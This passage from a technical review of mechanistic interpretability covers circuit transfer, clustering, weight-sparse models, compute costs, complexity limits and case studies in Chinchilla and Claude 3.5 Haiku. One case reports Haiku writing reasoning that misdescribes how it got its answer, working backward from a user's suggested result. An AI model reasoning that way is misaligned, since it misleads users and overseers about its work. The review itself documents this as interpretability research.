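| GPT-2 small | Names (both orders), letters | 0.73 / 0.60 | 0.83 / 0.56 | 0.30 |
| Llama 8B | Names (both orders), letters | 0.90 / 0.79 | 0.92 / 0.78 | 0.38 |
| Qwen 7B | Names (both orders), letters | 0.93 / 0.66 | 0.84 / 0.76 | 0.39 |
| Llama 8B | Three people, extra sentence | 0.98 / 0.73 | 0.98 / 0.91 | 0.47 |
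| Llama 8B | First box, last box | 0.97 / 0.79 | 0.91 / 0.52 | 0.45 |
| Qwen 7B | Third box, last box | 1.08 / 0.96 | 0.93 / 0.39 | 0.46 |
| Qwen 7B | Fourth box, last box | 0.98 / 0.92 | 0.93 / 0.63 | 0.48 |

Rai and colleagues take these seven as their strongest evidence that a model can use different mechanisms for one task. The split between names and letters is the most convincing, because it appears in all three models. The third-box result is weaker, because the last box's circuit counts as a failure there only for scoring lower than the third box's own circuit, 0.96 against 1.08. Its score is closer to the full model's 1.

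A circuit can also fail to transfer because the search found a poor circuit. In GPT-2 small, the passive circuit scored 0.72 on giver-first prompts, where the giver-first circuit scored 0.85. But the passive circuit scored only 0.52 on passive prompts, where the giver-first circuit again scored 0.85. The giver-first circuit also scored well on both names and letters, with 0.85 and 0.77. Either it contains two mechanisms, or names and letters share one that the other searches identified poorly.

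The threshold for failure accounts for variation in the test prompts but not for the variation between search samples described earlier. Circuits found on separate halves of the same variant's prompts had a Jaccard similarity of only 0.58, so modest overlap is normal even when the task is the same. The median similarity was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways and 0.45 for pairs that failed both ways.

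In Qwen, the circuit changed gradually with box position, with no obvious point at which one mechanism ended and another began. With eight boxes, circuits for neighbouring positions had similarities of 0.60 to 0.76, while those for the first and last positions had a similarity of 0.41. On questions about the last box, the first box's circuit scored 0.27, compared with 0.93 for the last box's own circuit.

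Other studies differ on how widely a circuit applies. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) also reports several families of indirect-object circuits, although some heads did nearly the same thing whichever name came first. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) describes a subject–verb agreement circuit that generalised much better. It scored 83% on one template and between 81% and 88% on altered versions of it, except when an adverb was added. Activations from other templates worked in the simplest template, but those from the simplest one didn't work well in the others.

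### Grouping the prompts before the search

A circuit can score well on faithfulness even when its dataset mixes prompts that the model handles by different mechanisms. Rai and colleagues showed this by combining addition and box prompts in equal numbers and searching for one circuit in Llama. That circuit scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, while circuits found separately for each task scored 0.92 and 0.60. Each separate circuit did poorly on the other task, with the addition circuit scoring −0.17 on boxes and the box circuit 0.12 on addition. Of the mixed circuit's edges, 28% were in both separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the box circuit and 2% in neither.

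This doesn't happen with every pair of tasks. With plain EAP instead of EAP-IG, the mixed circuit for the same two tasks scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on boxes.

Their remedy is to group the prompts before searching. For each prompt, they estimate every edge's importance and keep the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total importance. They compress each prompt's set to 20 numbers, cluster prompts with similar numbers, and search for a circuit in each cluster.

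When several tasks were mixed together, every cluster in all three models contained prompts from a single task. The method also separated most prompts in the seven difficult pairs. All the indirect-object prompts, and 87% to 99% of the box prompts, fell into clusters dominated by one variant, compared with 50% for random groups. The circuits separated the variants less clearly. Different circuits clearly covered different variants in four of the seven pairs, and a fifth pair showed a weaker pattern. Random groups produced a boundary between variants in two pairs.

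For the other 129 pairs, clustering wasn't consistently better than random grouping. Within a task, the researchers also had to supply the number of clusters, because the automatic rule typically produced about ten when there were only two or three variants. The clusters therefore provide hypotheses that need to be tested with the transfer procedure. Someone still has to work out what the prompts in each cluster have in common.

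### Circuits for ten string operations

Tasks that are built from one another allow a more specific question, whether a model reuses the circuit for a simple operation in a more complex one. Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024), in *Circuit Compositions*, which appeared at a conference in 2025, trained a 58-million-parameter transformer on ten operations on strings of symbols. Six of these change one string:

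| Operation | Result for A B C D |
|---|---|
| Copy | A B C D |
| Echo | A B C D D |
| Repeat | A B C D A B C D |
| Reverse | D C B A |
| Swap | D B C A |
| Shift | B C D A |

The other four operations join two strings or remove one of them. For each operation, the researchers learned a mask over individual activations and replaced the rest with their means. They measured faithfulness on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means the circuit and the model have identical output distributions. Every circuit scored at least 0.90 on its own operation.

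Averaging transfer scores over the whole output was misleading. The copy circuit scored 0.64 on the swap task, but only 0.01 at the positions where copying and swapping give different symbols. In the example above, B and C are in the same places after either operation, so a circuit that only copies gets them right. When two tasks share part of their answers, the test has to score the part that differs.

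Counting shared nodes instead of edges, most pairs of circuits had a Jaccard similarity of 0.20 to 0.30. Reverse, swap and shift overlapped more, at 0.36 to 0.42, but their circuits transferred less well than the others. Transfer was also one-sided. The repeat circuit copied strings with 90% accuracy, but the copy circuit couldn't repeat them, even though repeating a string is the same as copying it twice.

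Mondorf and colleagues then combined circuits by keeping every node in either one. Neither the repeat circuit nor the reverse circuit could do the echo task, but together they reached 78% accuracy. The swap and reverse circuits together reached 33% on the shift task. But combining circuits could also make one of them worse at its own task. The reverse circuit alone had 96% accuracy on reversal problems, and adding the swap circuit cut this to 45%.

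The 78% suggests that parts of the two circuits can work together, but a combined circuit is also larger than either original. Adding the same number of random nodes to one of the originals would help test whether size alone could explain the result. The model was small and trained only on these operations, so the result is weak evidence that language models build complex skills by combining circuits.

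### From one prompt to all prompts in feature circuits

An attribution graph covers only one prompt, so each of its edges raises the same question about other prompts. Part of an edge's weight passes directly through the residual stream, and attention heads carry the rest. The direct part is the first feature's activation multiplied by a number that never changes, the virtual weight. In the notation used for attribution graphs, Ameisen and colleagues define it as

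V(s→t) = u_t · Σ_{ℓ_s ≤ ℓ < ℓ_t} d_{s,ℓ}

This is the formula for an edge without the activation and the frozen Jacobian. None of its terms depend on the prompt, so one could in principle calculate V for every pair of features and get a map of the whole replacement model.

The problem is interference, which arises because millions of features share a residual stream with far fewer dimensions. Nearly every pair of features therefore has a nonzero virtual weight. Two features that are never active on the same text can have a large virtual weight between them, even though it never affects what the model does. For a feature that promotes the names of games, many of the largest virtual weights connected it to features with no clear relation to games.

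One solution is to weight each connection by how often the two features are active together:

weighted V(s→t) = V(s→t) · E[a_s a_t] / E[a_t]

E is an average over a large sample of text. Suppose feature t has an activation of 1 on two of ten tokens and 0 on the rest. Then E[a_t] = 0.2. The table shows three features that could influence feature t.

| Source feature | V | E[a_s a_t] | Weighted V |
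|---|---|---|---|
| Never active when t is | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Has activation 4 whenever t is active | 0.5 | 0.8 | 2 |
| Keeps t inactive whenever it is active | −5 | 0 | 0 |

The weighting correctly removes the first connection, which is interference, but it also removes the third, even though that feature keeps t inactive on some text. Many more of the game feature's top connections made sense after weighting. However, Ameisen and colleagues found that many extremely small virtual weights then ranked highly because their features often occurred together.

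They had more success by looking only at features active on a narrow set of prompts. They ran 10,000 addition problems and kept the features active on at least ten of them. Most of the remaining connections were easy to interpret. For example, features that promote numbers ending in 5 received input from features for 6 + 9 and for 7 + 8. This extends the graph for 36 + 59 to addition in general, at least for problems written in that format. The extended graph still describes the replacement model and omits the information attention heads carry, so its connections need testing in the original model.

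### Circuits in models of different sizes

A list of edges can't be transferred to a model with a different number of layers and heads. Researchers have to compare what the components do instead, such as whether both models have heads that attend to the right name and copy it to the output.

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) followed circuits for simple tasks through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Attention heads with the same functions appeared after similar amounts of training text in models of different sizes. Individual heads could later gain or lose a function, but the overall algorithm stayed much the same. This is good evidence for studying small models first, though it comes from one model family trained on the same data.

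Newer results are more mixed. The split between names and letters appeared in GPT-2 small and in two models about 60 times its size. But Llama was the only model in which three-person prompts and prompts with an extra sentence failed to transfer in both directions, and the most harmful kind of change differed between models. Results from a small model can therefore help researchers choose which variants to test in a large one, but not predict which of them will share a circuit.

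Fine-tuning is easier to study, because the model keeps its architecture and each head can be compared with the same head before fine-tuning. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024), Prakash, Shaham and colleagues compared Llama 7B with fine-tuned versions of it on the box task. All of the models used largely the same circuit, and the fine-tuned ones were mainly better at using information about the object's position.

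That finding may not cover every way a model can solve the task. According to Rai and colleagues, Gur-Arieh and colleagues (2025) found three interacting mechanisms for the task where earlier work had identified one circuit. Running the old circuit in a fine-tuned model can't reveal components that fine-tuning has added. Finding those requires repeating the search on the new model and comparing the results.

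### Weight-sparse transformers

Another approach is to train a small model that is easy to interpret and then link it to an ordinary one. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, from OpenAI, trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained.

They tested the models on 20 simple choices, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. They used a learned mask to find the smallest circuit that did each task to a set standard. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models that predicted code equally well.

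The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first MLP, one neuron detects a quotation mark and another identifies its type. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type. These components have 41 connections to the rest of the model, so the circuit describes only some of what they do.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tested whether single weights in weight-sparse transformers have a role that can be described. Its automated method found a description for up to 20–30% of the nonzero weights that matter most to the model's predictions, compared with 0–3% in dense models.

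Weight-sparse models are very inefficient to train and run, and the OpenAI researchers doubt that they will ever match leading models. The researchers hadn't been able to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They therefore also trained sparse models to imitate an existing dense one, with a bridge between the two models before each attention part and each MLP. One half of each bridge translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and the other half translates them back.

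Training rewards accurate translation between the sparse and dense models. It also runs hybrids that start in one model and continue in the other, and penalises them if their output differs from the dense model's. This pushes the sparse model to work in the same way as the dense one more strongly than matching the final output alone would, but doesn't guarantee that it will. The direct test is to change one readable unit in the sparse model, translate the change, and see whether the dense model responds as expected from the sparse circuit. The researchers describe their results with bridges as preliminary.

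### What would count as carrying over to a larger model

In the same project, a prediction based on one model's circuit also held for other models. The circuit is in a sparse model that has to decide whether a Python list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages that signal over all the tokens so far, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough. A nested list with two opening brackets in 10 tokens gives an average of 0.2. With 40 tokens, the average is 0.05, lower than the 0.1 of a flat list with one opening bracket in 10 tokens. This implies that the model will fail on long nested lists, and it does. Dense models of similar ability failed in the same way.

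This is stronger evidence than finding that both models can close brackets, because the circuit predicted a specific and surprising error. But a dense model could fail on long lists for another reason, and a model with similar ability is not necessarily larger. Showing that the averaging mechanism carries over to a larger model would first require finding a signal in that model that falls as the list gets longer. Raising that signal without changing the prompt should then restore the second bracket, while an equally large change elsewhere should not. The effect should also hold for lists with different contents and layouts. If the larger model closes long lists correctly, it may have replaced the mechanism or added another, and the small model's circuit does not explain its behaviour.

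## Counting the cost as models grow

A few lines of arithmetic are enough to estimate the compute that an analysis will need. The usual unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation. A transformer performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter for every token it reads, so

cost of one run ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens

The example model here has 70 billion parameters, 80 layers, 64 heads per layer and a residual stream of width 8,192, roughly the dimensions of Llama 3 70B. One run on a 2,000-token prompt requires 2 × 70 billion × 2,000 = 2.8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. An H100, a data-centre chip from Nvidia, can sustain perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second, so the run takes about 0.7 seconds. All the figures for this model are estimates calculated in this way, not measurements. The formula leaves out comparing queries with keys, which adds about 4% here but a larger share on longer prompts.

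### Patching one piece at a time

The model has 80 × (64 + 1) = 5,200 components. These form 5,200 × 5,199 / 2 ≈ 13.5 million pairs, and nearly every pair is an edge. The table gives the cost for a single pair of prompts.

| What the researcher measures | Runs | Time on one H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Each component, at all positions together | 5,200 | 1 hour |
| Each component at each position | 10.4 million | 2,000 hours |
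| Each edge, at all positions together | 13.5 million | 2,600 hours |
| Gradient estimate for every edge | about 4 | 4 seconds |

At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour, patching the components costs about $3 and patching the edges costs nearly $8,000. For 200 pairs of prompts, patching the edges would take more than 500,000 hours, while the gradient estimate would take about 13 minutes.

The gradient estimate takes about as much compute as four forward passes because, as Nanda notes, a backward pass takes about twice as much as a forward one. Half of the backward pass normally goes to computing gradients for the weights, which this method doesn't use, so code that skips them can reduce the total to about three. Multiplying activations by gradients for 13.5 million edges at 2,000 positions adds about a second. EAP-IG with five steps repeats the forward and backward passes five times but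 finishes in under 20 seconds.

The gap in compute between patching every edge and estimating the effects with gradients widens with depth. Doubling the number of layers doubles the compute for each run and quadruples the number of edges, so patching every edge takes eight times as much compute. The gradient estimate still needs the same number of runs.

Nanda made a similar comparison for GPT-2 XL and called it somewhat unfair, because nobody has to patch everything at the finest level. In the 70-billion-parameter model, a researcher could patch each component at all positions at once, then patch only the 20 most important ones at each position separately. That takes 5,200 + 20 × 2,000 = 45,200 runs, or about nine hours instead of 2,000. The shortcut fails if a component's effects at two positions cancel out.

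Studies also count edges differently. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* counts separate edges into each head's query, key and value, which gives 3.87 million edges in CodeLlama-13B. The 70-billion-parameter model has about 40 million edges when counted the same way.

### Estimated and measured times

The same paper timed three search methods on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, using one H100:

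| Method | 200 prompts | 400 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 5.2 hours | 11.3 hours | not run |
| EAP | 21 seconds | 43 seconds | 3.4 hours |
| Learned edge mask | 46 minutes | 49 minutes | 51 minutes |

The mask's time barely changes because the researchers kept the number of training steps fixed. It is faster than EAP at 100,000 prompts, but EAP gained nothing from the extra prompts. The KL divergence of EAP's circuits from the model was 3.47 with 200 prompts and 3.78 with 100,000. The mask's circuits were far closer to the model, at 0.25 and 0.20, so the 46 minutes improved the result on this task.

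These timings also show that a FLOP estimate can be far too low. ACDC spent at least 0.58 seconds on each of the graph's 32,491 edges. If the prompts averaged 20 tokens, the formula predicts about 0.002 seconds per edge for 200 prompts, about 250 times less. A small model leaves most of an H100 idle, and the search software does work that the formula doesn't include. Larger models use more of the chip, but it is safer to treat the formula as a lower limit and time a few runs before budgeting for a million runs.

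### Memory

The model's weights take up 140 GB at two bytes per number, and a standard H100 has 80 GB of memory, so the model needs at least two H100s. The hours above are totals over all the chips in use.

Patching also needs the stored outputs of another run. If the researcher stores each component's output as a full residual-stream vector, one prompt takes

5,200 × 2,000 × 8,192 × 2 bytes ≈ 170 GB

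Most of this is redundant. A head computes only 128 numbers per token before its output matrix spreads them over 8,192 dimensions, and one can store those 128 instead:

80 × (64 × 128 + 8,192) × 2,000 × 2 bytes ≈ 5.2 GB

Edge Pruning keeps the full-width vectors because each component takes its own mixture of all earlier outputs as input while the mask is being trained. This helps explain why Edge Pruning used 32 H100s for CodeLlama-13B, whose weights would fit on one.

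A backward pass also needs the intermediate values of the forward pass. A typical layer produces about 16 vectors of the stream's width per token, half of them inside the MLP, and storing these for the whole prompt across all layers takes 42 GB. Keeping only the stream at the entrance to each layer reduces this to 2.6 GB, but the model then has to compute every layer a second time. Attention patterns take another 41 GB if the software stores them. Their size grows with the square of the prompt's length, so they would take about 4 TB for a prompt of 20,000 tokens.

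### Training a cross-layer transcoder

Circuits of learned features have a large cost before the first prompt. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature has one encoder vector and one decoder vector for every layer it writes to. With L layers, a feature at the first layer has L decoder vectors and a feature at the last layer has one, for an average of (L + 1)/2 if the features are spread evenly. The total is

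parameters = features × width × (1 + (L + 1)/2)

Training takes about six FLOPs per parameter for each token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. This formula can be checked against the cost estimates Ameisen and colleagues published for two models in Gemma 2, Google's 2024 open-weight family.

| | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | 80-layer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 26 | 42 | 80 |
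| Width | 2,304 | 3,584 | 8,192 |
| Features | 2 million | 5 million | 10 million |
| Training tokens | 1 billion | 3 billion | 10 billion |
| Parameters, by the formula | 67 billion | 403 billion | 3.4 trillion |
| FLOP, by the formula | 4.0 × 10²⁰ | 7.3 × 10²¹ | 2.0 × 10²³ |
| FLOP, Ameisen and colleagues | 3.8 × 10²⁰ | 6.9 × 10²¹ | – |
| H100-hours | 210 | 3,844 | about 110,000 |

The formula gives values about 5% above both published figures. The hours for the Gemma models also come from Ameisen and colleagues, who assume the chips run at half their peak speed, or about 5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second. The last column uses the same speed.

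The 80-layer transcoder would have nearly 50 times as many parameters as the model it imitates. Training software commonly uses about 16 bytes of memory per parameter to store the weight, its gradient and the optimiser's running averages. The transcoder would therefore need 54 TB, which would fill about 680 H100s. Training on them would take a week and cost about $340,000 at $3 per GPU-hour.

Ten million features may not be enough. Anthropic trained 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, on about 16 billion tokens. Using as many features and tokens for the 80-layer model would take about 540,000 H100-hours. That is still modest next to training the model itself, which takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens. The 10-million-feature transcoder would add 3% to this, and the 30-million-feature one about 16%. A developer can provide that much extra compute much more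 easily than a university group can.

Per-layer transcoders have one encoder and one decoder vector per feature. With 10 million features in total, a set for the 80-layer model would have 164 billion parameters and take about 5,500 H100-hours to train, a twentieth of what the cross-layer design would need. But Ameisen and colleagues found that the cross-layer design needed many fewer features to reach the same quality. With equal training compute, it did better on some measures and about equally well on others. The cross-layer design also requires more communication between chips, because each chip holds only some of the features and the chips have to add up their partial predictions for all layers. They report that this multiplies the network bandwidth needed by the number of layers in the model.

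### What released feature sets cost

Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Gemma Scope* that the high cost of training a full set of sparse autoencoders limited research outside industry. They released autoencoders for every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and for some layers of the 27B model. Google DeepMind (2024) put the compute at about 15% of that used to train Gemma 2 9B, not counting compute for the larger teacher model. Gemma 2 9B was trained on about 8 trillion tokens, so 15% is roughly 6.5 × 10²² FLOP, or 36,000 H100-hours.

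Storage was a problem of its own. The project saved about 20 pebibytes of activations to disk, which the company compares to a million copies of English Wikipedia. The reason is easy to see in the 80-layer example. Training a transcoder requires the input and output of every MLP, or

2 × 80 × 8,192 × 2 bytes ≈ 2.6 MB per token

and 10 billion tokens make 26 petabytes. Running the model again whenever the activations are needed would cost only about 800 H100-hours per pass, less than 1% of the training bill. Saved activations are more useful when one trains hundreds of autoencoders on the same data, as Google DeepMind did. They also make it easier to shuffle the tokens, and Ameisen and colleagues found that training without shuffling gave significantly worse results.

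The successor, Gemma Scope 2, covers all the Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Google DeepMind (2025) reports storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than a trillion parameters for it. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes autoencoders and transcoders for every layer, along with some multi-layer versions for tracing circuits. But Google DeepMind's *gemma scope 2 4b it* page lists cross-layer transcoders only for the models with 270 million and 1 billion parameters. Their size in larger models is a likely reason. Gemma 3 27B has 62 layers and a width of 5,376, so by the parameter formula, a single cross-layer transcoder with 5 million features would have about 870 billion parameters, close to the trillion given as the minimum for the entire release.

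### Ways to make training cheaper

Few features are active on any one token, but standard training multiplies by every feature's vectors. Specialised code could skip the inactive features everywhere except in the encoder's forward pass, which determines which features are active. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that this could cut a cross-layer transcoder's compute by a factor of up to half the number of layers. For the 80-layer model, this would at best reduce 110,000 hours to about 2,800. They hadn't built it, and the saving could be smaller because their training method also sends gradients to inactive features and the network connections would probably become the bottleneck. The transcoder would still have 3.4 trillion parameters to store.

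Another of their untested suggestions would make the transcoder itself smaller. Features could share one matrix for each pair of layers instead of each having its own decoder vector for every later layer. With 3,160 pairs of layers, the shared matrices would have 212 billion parameters and the features' own vectors 164 billion. Together that is 376 billion, about a ninth of the original total. This works only if most features change in the same way from one layer to another.

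*Group-SAE* (2024) trains one autoencoder per group of layers, so groups of four would cut 80 autoencoders to 20. This suits transcoders less well, because neighbouring layers can have similar residual streams while their MLPs compute different things. Ameisen and colleagues also mention work that divides a set of features into "experts" to save compute.

The larger change in 2026 is that some researchers no longer train features. Finding a neuron circuit like those of Arora and colleagues takes only the compute needed to run the model and estimate gradients. Whether this saves effort overall depends on how interpretable neurons are, which is disputed. If the resulting graph takes longer to read, the extra time may outweigh the compute saved.

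### Computing a graph and reading it

With a trained transcoder, the computation needed for an attribution graph depends on how many features are active, because the algorithm makes one backward pass for each feature whose incoming edges it calculates. Suppose the 70-billion-parameter model had 235 active features per token, as Haiku's largest transcoder did. A 100-token prompt would then have 23,500 active features. If each pass needs as much computation as a forward run, the full graph would take about 14 minutes. A 2,000-token prompt has 20 times as many features and each pass needs 20 times as much computation, so the graph would take 91 hours. The actual times should be shorter, because the passes skip the frozen MLPs, which hold most of the parameters.

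Ameisen and colleagues avoid much of this by starting at the output and always expanding the feature that seems most influential so far. Stopping after 5,000 features would cut the time needed to build the 2,000-token graph to about an hour.

The scarcer resource is often the researcher's time. Grouping the features of one graph into supernodes and labelling them can take one to two hours, according to Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*. They had GPT-5 mini, a small commercial language model, do the job instead:

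1. It describes each feature from five texts that activate it and the tokens the feature promotes or suppresses.
2. It sorts the 50 most influential features into named groups.
3. It assigns the other features in batches of 50, usually to existing groups.
4. It merges groups that mean the same thing and drops irrelevant ones.

This cost about $0.05 for a graph of 40 to 80 features and $0.60 for one of about 585. The researchers compared the groups with ones made by people on 15 graphs from Gemma 2 2B, with a language model as the judge. In the feature test, the judge read a group's description and had to pick the one feature out of ten that belonged to the group. In the text test, it had to find the five texts out of ten that activate features in the group.

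| Grouping | Feature test | Text test | Features per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 66.6% | 81.8% | 4.9 |
| Automatic, top 50 features | 80.8% | 81.7% | 4.0 |
| Automatic, top 100 features | 83.1% | 82.1% | 7.1 |
| Automatic, all features | 93.4% | 83.2% | 26.4 |
| Random | 22.1% | 54.7% | – |

The automatic and human groups score nearly the same on the text test. The automatic groups lead on the feature test, but that test favors them because the pipeline formed its groups from short written descriptions and the judge also matched descriptions of this kind. A person may group two features because they play the same part in the circuit, even if their descriptions differ, and this would lower the human groups' score.

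Patel and colleagues also tested the pipeline on 100 questions with a known intermediate step. For example, "the capital of the state containing Dallas" requires the model to find Texas before Austin. The pipeline found a group of features for the intermediate place in 97 questions. In two others it missed features that were in the pruned graph, and in the last the graph contained no such features. Suppressing these groups lowered the probability of the right capital, and doubling their activation raised it, so the labelled features were ones the model used.

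On arithmetic problems, however, the labels were too coarse to show the known structure of the calculation. The pipeline ignores where in the prompt and at which layer a feature is active, and which features drive it. *ADAG* (2026) uses more of this information, grouping components by which input tokens influence them and which outputs they influence. A language model then describes what a group responds to, and the description is scored by how well it predicts those influences.

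Cheap labels let researchers search for graphs worth reading. Patel and colleagues annotated 1,000 graphs of Wikipedia sentences, which would cost about $50 at the lower price and would take at least 1,000 hours by hand. Another model rated the graphs, and the researchers read the top ten and found two interesting ones. In one, features for rivers were active after "the highway begins to follow the North", before the model being analysed wrote "Fork" and went on to name a river. Nobody checked how many interesting graphs were discarded because of their ratings.

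### Questions that more hardware may not answer

The computation needed for the analyses so far grows in proportion to the size of the model, or to its square or cube. Trying every possible circuit to find the best one would take far more, because 5,200 components have 2^5,200 subsets, a number with more than 1,500 digits. That count doesn't rule out an algorithm that finds the best circuit without trying them all.

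Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied this for multilayer perceptrons, with each neuron as a unit. An algorithm counts as efficient here if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size. No known algorithm solves an NP-hard problem efficiently in every case, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

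| Question about a network | Worst case |
|---|---|
| Can k neurons or fewer reproduce the output on this input? | NP-complete |
| Can k neurons or fewer reproduce the output on every input? | Believed harder still |
| Does ablating some set of at most k neurons change this output? | NP-complete |
| Can patching at most k neurons carry an answer over to a given set of other inputs? | NP-complete |
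| Do some k neurons or fewer include a member of every sufficient circuit? | NP-hard |
| Does this output survive the ablation of any k neurons from a given set? | Intractable in general, but feasible for a small set |
| Which neurons respond to one set of inputs and not to another? | Efficient |
| Which circuit is sufficient and has at least one neuron it can't lose? | Efficient |

NP-complete problems are NP-hard problems whose proposed solutions are easy to check. Adolfi and colleagues also proved that the sufficient-circuit problem stays intractable even for shallow networks and small circuits. They proved that counting sufficient circuits is intractable too, and that, under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can guarantee finding a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest one.

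The last row of the table describes a quasi-minimal circuit, which is easy to find. Ablating none of the components preserves the behaviour and ablating all of them destroys it, so if they are ablated one after another, in any order, removing one of them must break the behaviour. A binary search finds such a component in about 13 tests for a model with 5,200 components. The circuit may still contain thousands of unnecessary components.

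Stricter requirements take more computation. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, show that finding a circuit in which every component is necessary can take a number of tests proportional to the square of the number of components. At 0.7 seconds a test, that is around 5,000 hours for the 70-billion-parameter model. The resulting circuit may still contain a smaller one that works. Suppose a model adds three outputs, x, 5 and −5. Removing any one of them changes the total, so a search that removes one component at a time keeps all three, even though x alone gives the same total.

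This can't happen if adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. Hadad and colleagues prove that, under this condition, a single pass through the components leaves a circuit that contains no smaller faithful circuit. Components that work against the right answer, such as the negative name movers, are a reason to doubt that language models meet the condition under ordinary tests.

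They also used software that proves properties of neural networks to search for circuits guaranteed to stay close to the model's output for every input in a small region around the tested ones. On four image-recognition tasks, this took between 3 and 50 minutes per circuit, compared with less than a second for a search that only tested samples. The circuits found by sampling stayed close to the model's output throughout the region in only 10% to 47% of cases. Guaranteeing the result for a whole range of replacement values took up to 90 minutes. These networks are tiny compared with language models, and the proof software doesn't yet scale to large networks.

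The complexity results rule out a fast method that finds the smallest circuit in every network, unless a widely held belief in computer science is wrong. They don't show that any particular trained model is a hard case. Training might produce networks with a structure that makes the search easy, although Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far points the other way. Their proofs also require the circuit to match the output exactly, and leave open whether accepting an approximate match would make the search easier. In practice, researchers accept circuits that reproduce most of the behaviour. Fast searches do find such circuits, but they can't show that a circuit is the smallest one.

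## What has been done on the largest models, and what stands in the way

Most of the component circuits described so far come from models with 13 billion parameters or fewer. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt at circuit analysis on a much larger model, Google DeepMind's Chinchilla. It has 70 billion parameters and 5,200 components, like the example model in the cost estimates above.

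### Multiple-choice questions in Chinchilla

Lieberum and colleagues gave Chinchilla multiple-choice questions to answer by writing A, B, C or D. They studied only how the model finds the letter that matches the right answer, not how it knows which answer is right. They chose questions from six subjects in which it did well.

The researchers first looked for components that directly affect the output. This search needed no patching, because one normal run gives every component's direct effect on the logits if the final normalisation scale is held fixed. They also subtracted each component's average effect on the four letters, to separate how the model chooses between letters from what makes it answer with a letter at all.

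Averaged over 128 questions, 32 heads and 13 MLPs, less than 1% of the model's components, supplied 80% of the positive direct effect. Copying the outputs of these 45 components from the run on one question into the run on another carried over most of the model's ability to pick the first question's letter.

The most informative heads, called correct letter heads, attend from the final token to the letter of the right answer and copy it to the output. Other heads attend evenly to all four letters or mostly to one fixed letter, and most of the MLPs contribute strongly to only one or two letters. Lieberum and colleagues also found heads that carry information from the text of the right answer to the final token, but studied these only briefly, so the circuit covers little more than the last step.

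They then asked what the correct-letter heads respond to. They compressed each head's queries and keys to three dimensions without loss of performance, and guessed that these dimensions represent "the Nth item in a list". If so, the compressed heads should also work when the list looks different.

| Change to the prompt | Result with the compressed heads |
|---|---|
| Other separators, or no introductory sentence | No significant difference |
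| Random capital letters instead of A–D | A third to a half of the loss recovered |
| The numbers 1–4 instead of A–D | The whole model did poorly, and these heads contributed almost nothing |

So the three dimensions partly represent a position in a list and partly the letters A to D. Finding the heads was easier than describing what information they use. In the patching results, the two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects, and Lieberum and colleagues had no satisfying explanation for this.

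### Case studies of Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used attribution graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. They estimate that the graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are successes, and even in these they explain only a small fraction of what the model does on each prompt.

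In their first case, the model has to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph has a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". But the graph also has direct edges from Dallas to Austin, so the model uses a shortcut as well as the two-step route.

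In another case, Haiku had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active on the line break, before the model wrote the second line. Suppressing them and activating a feature for "green" affected the last word of the second line, but only when the change was made at the line break. The researchers found such planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In the rest, the model may not have planned ahead, or the transcoder may have missed the features.

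The graphs can also show that a model's written reasoning misdescribes how it got its answer. In one prompt, the user asked for a calculation that multiplies cos(23423) by 5, and suggested that the final answer was 4. Haiku gave the cosine as 0.8, and the graph traces that value back to the suggested 4 and the coming multiplication by 5. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the written reasoning changed to reach the new one. The graph doesn't show why Haiku used the hint, because it leaves out how attention patterns form.

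*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) discusses a medical case from the same work. The prompt describes a woman 30 weeks pregnant with severe abdominal pain, a mild headache and nausea, and asks which other symptom to check for. Haiku suggested visual disturbances. When the researchers suppressed the features for its leading diagnosis, it instead suggested decreased appetite, which fits its alternative diagnosis. This change in the output is stronger evidence than a change in another feature, because the patching method used by Lindsey and colleagues guarantees some of the effects on features. They regard effects on the output as their most important check for this reason.

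### What developers report about current models

Developers publish a system card with a new model to describe its abilities and the safety tests they ran. Anthropic's 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 lists three interpretability methods in its alignment assessment: attribution graphs, sparse autoencoder features and activation oracles. An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Anthropic describes all three methods as practical tools for investigating behaviour.

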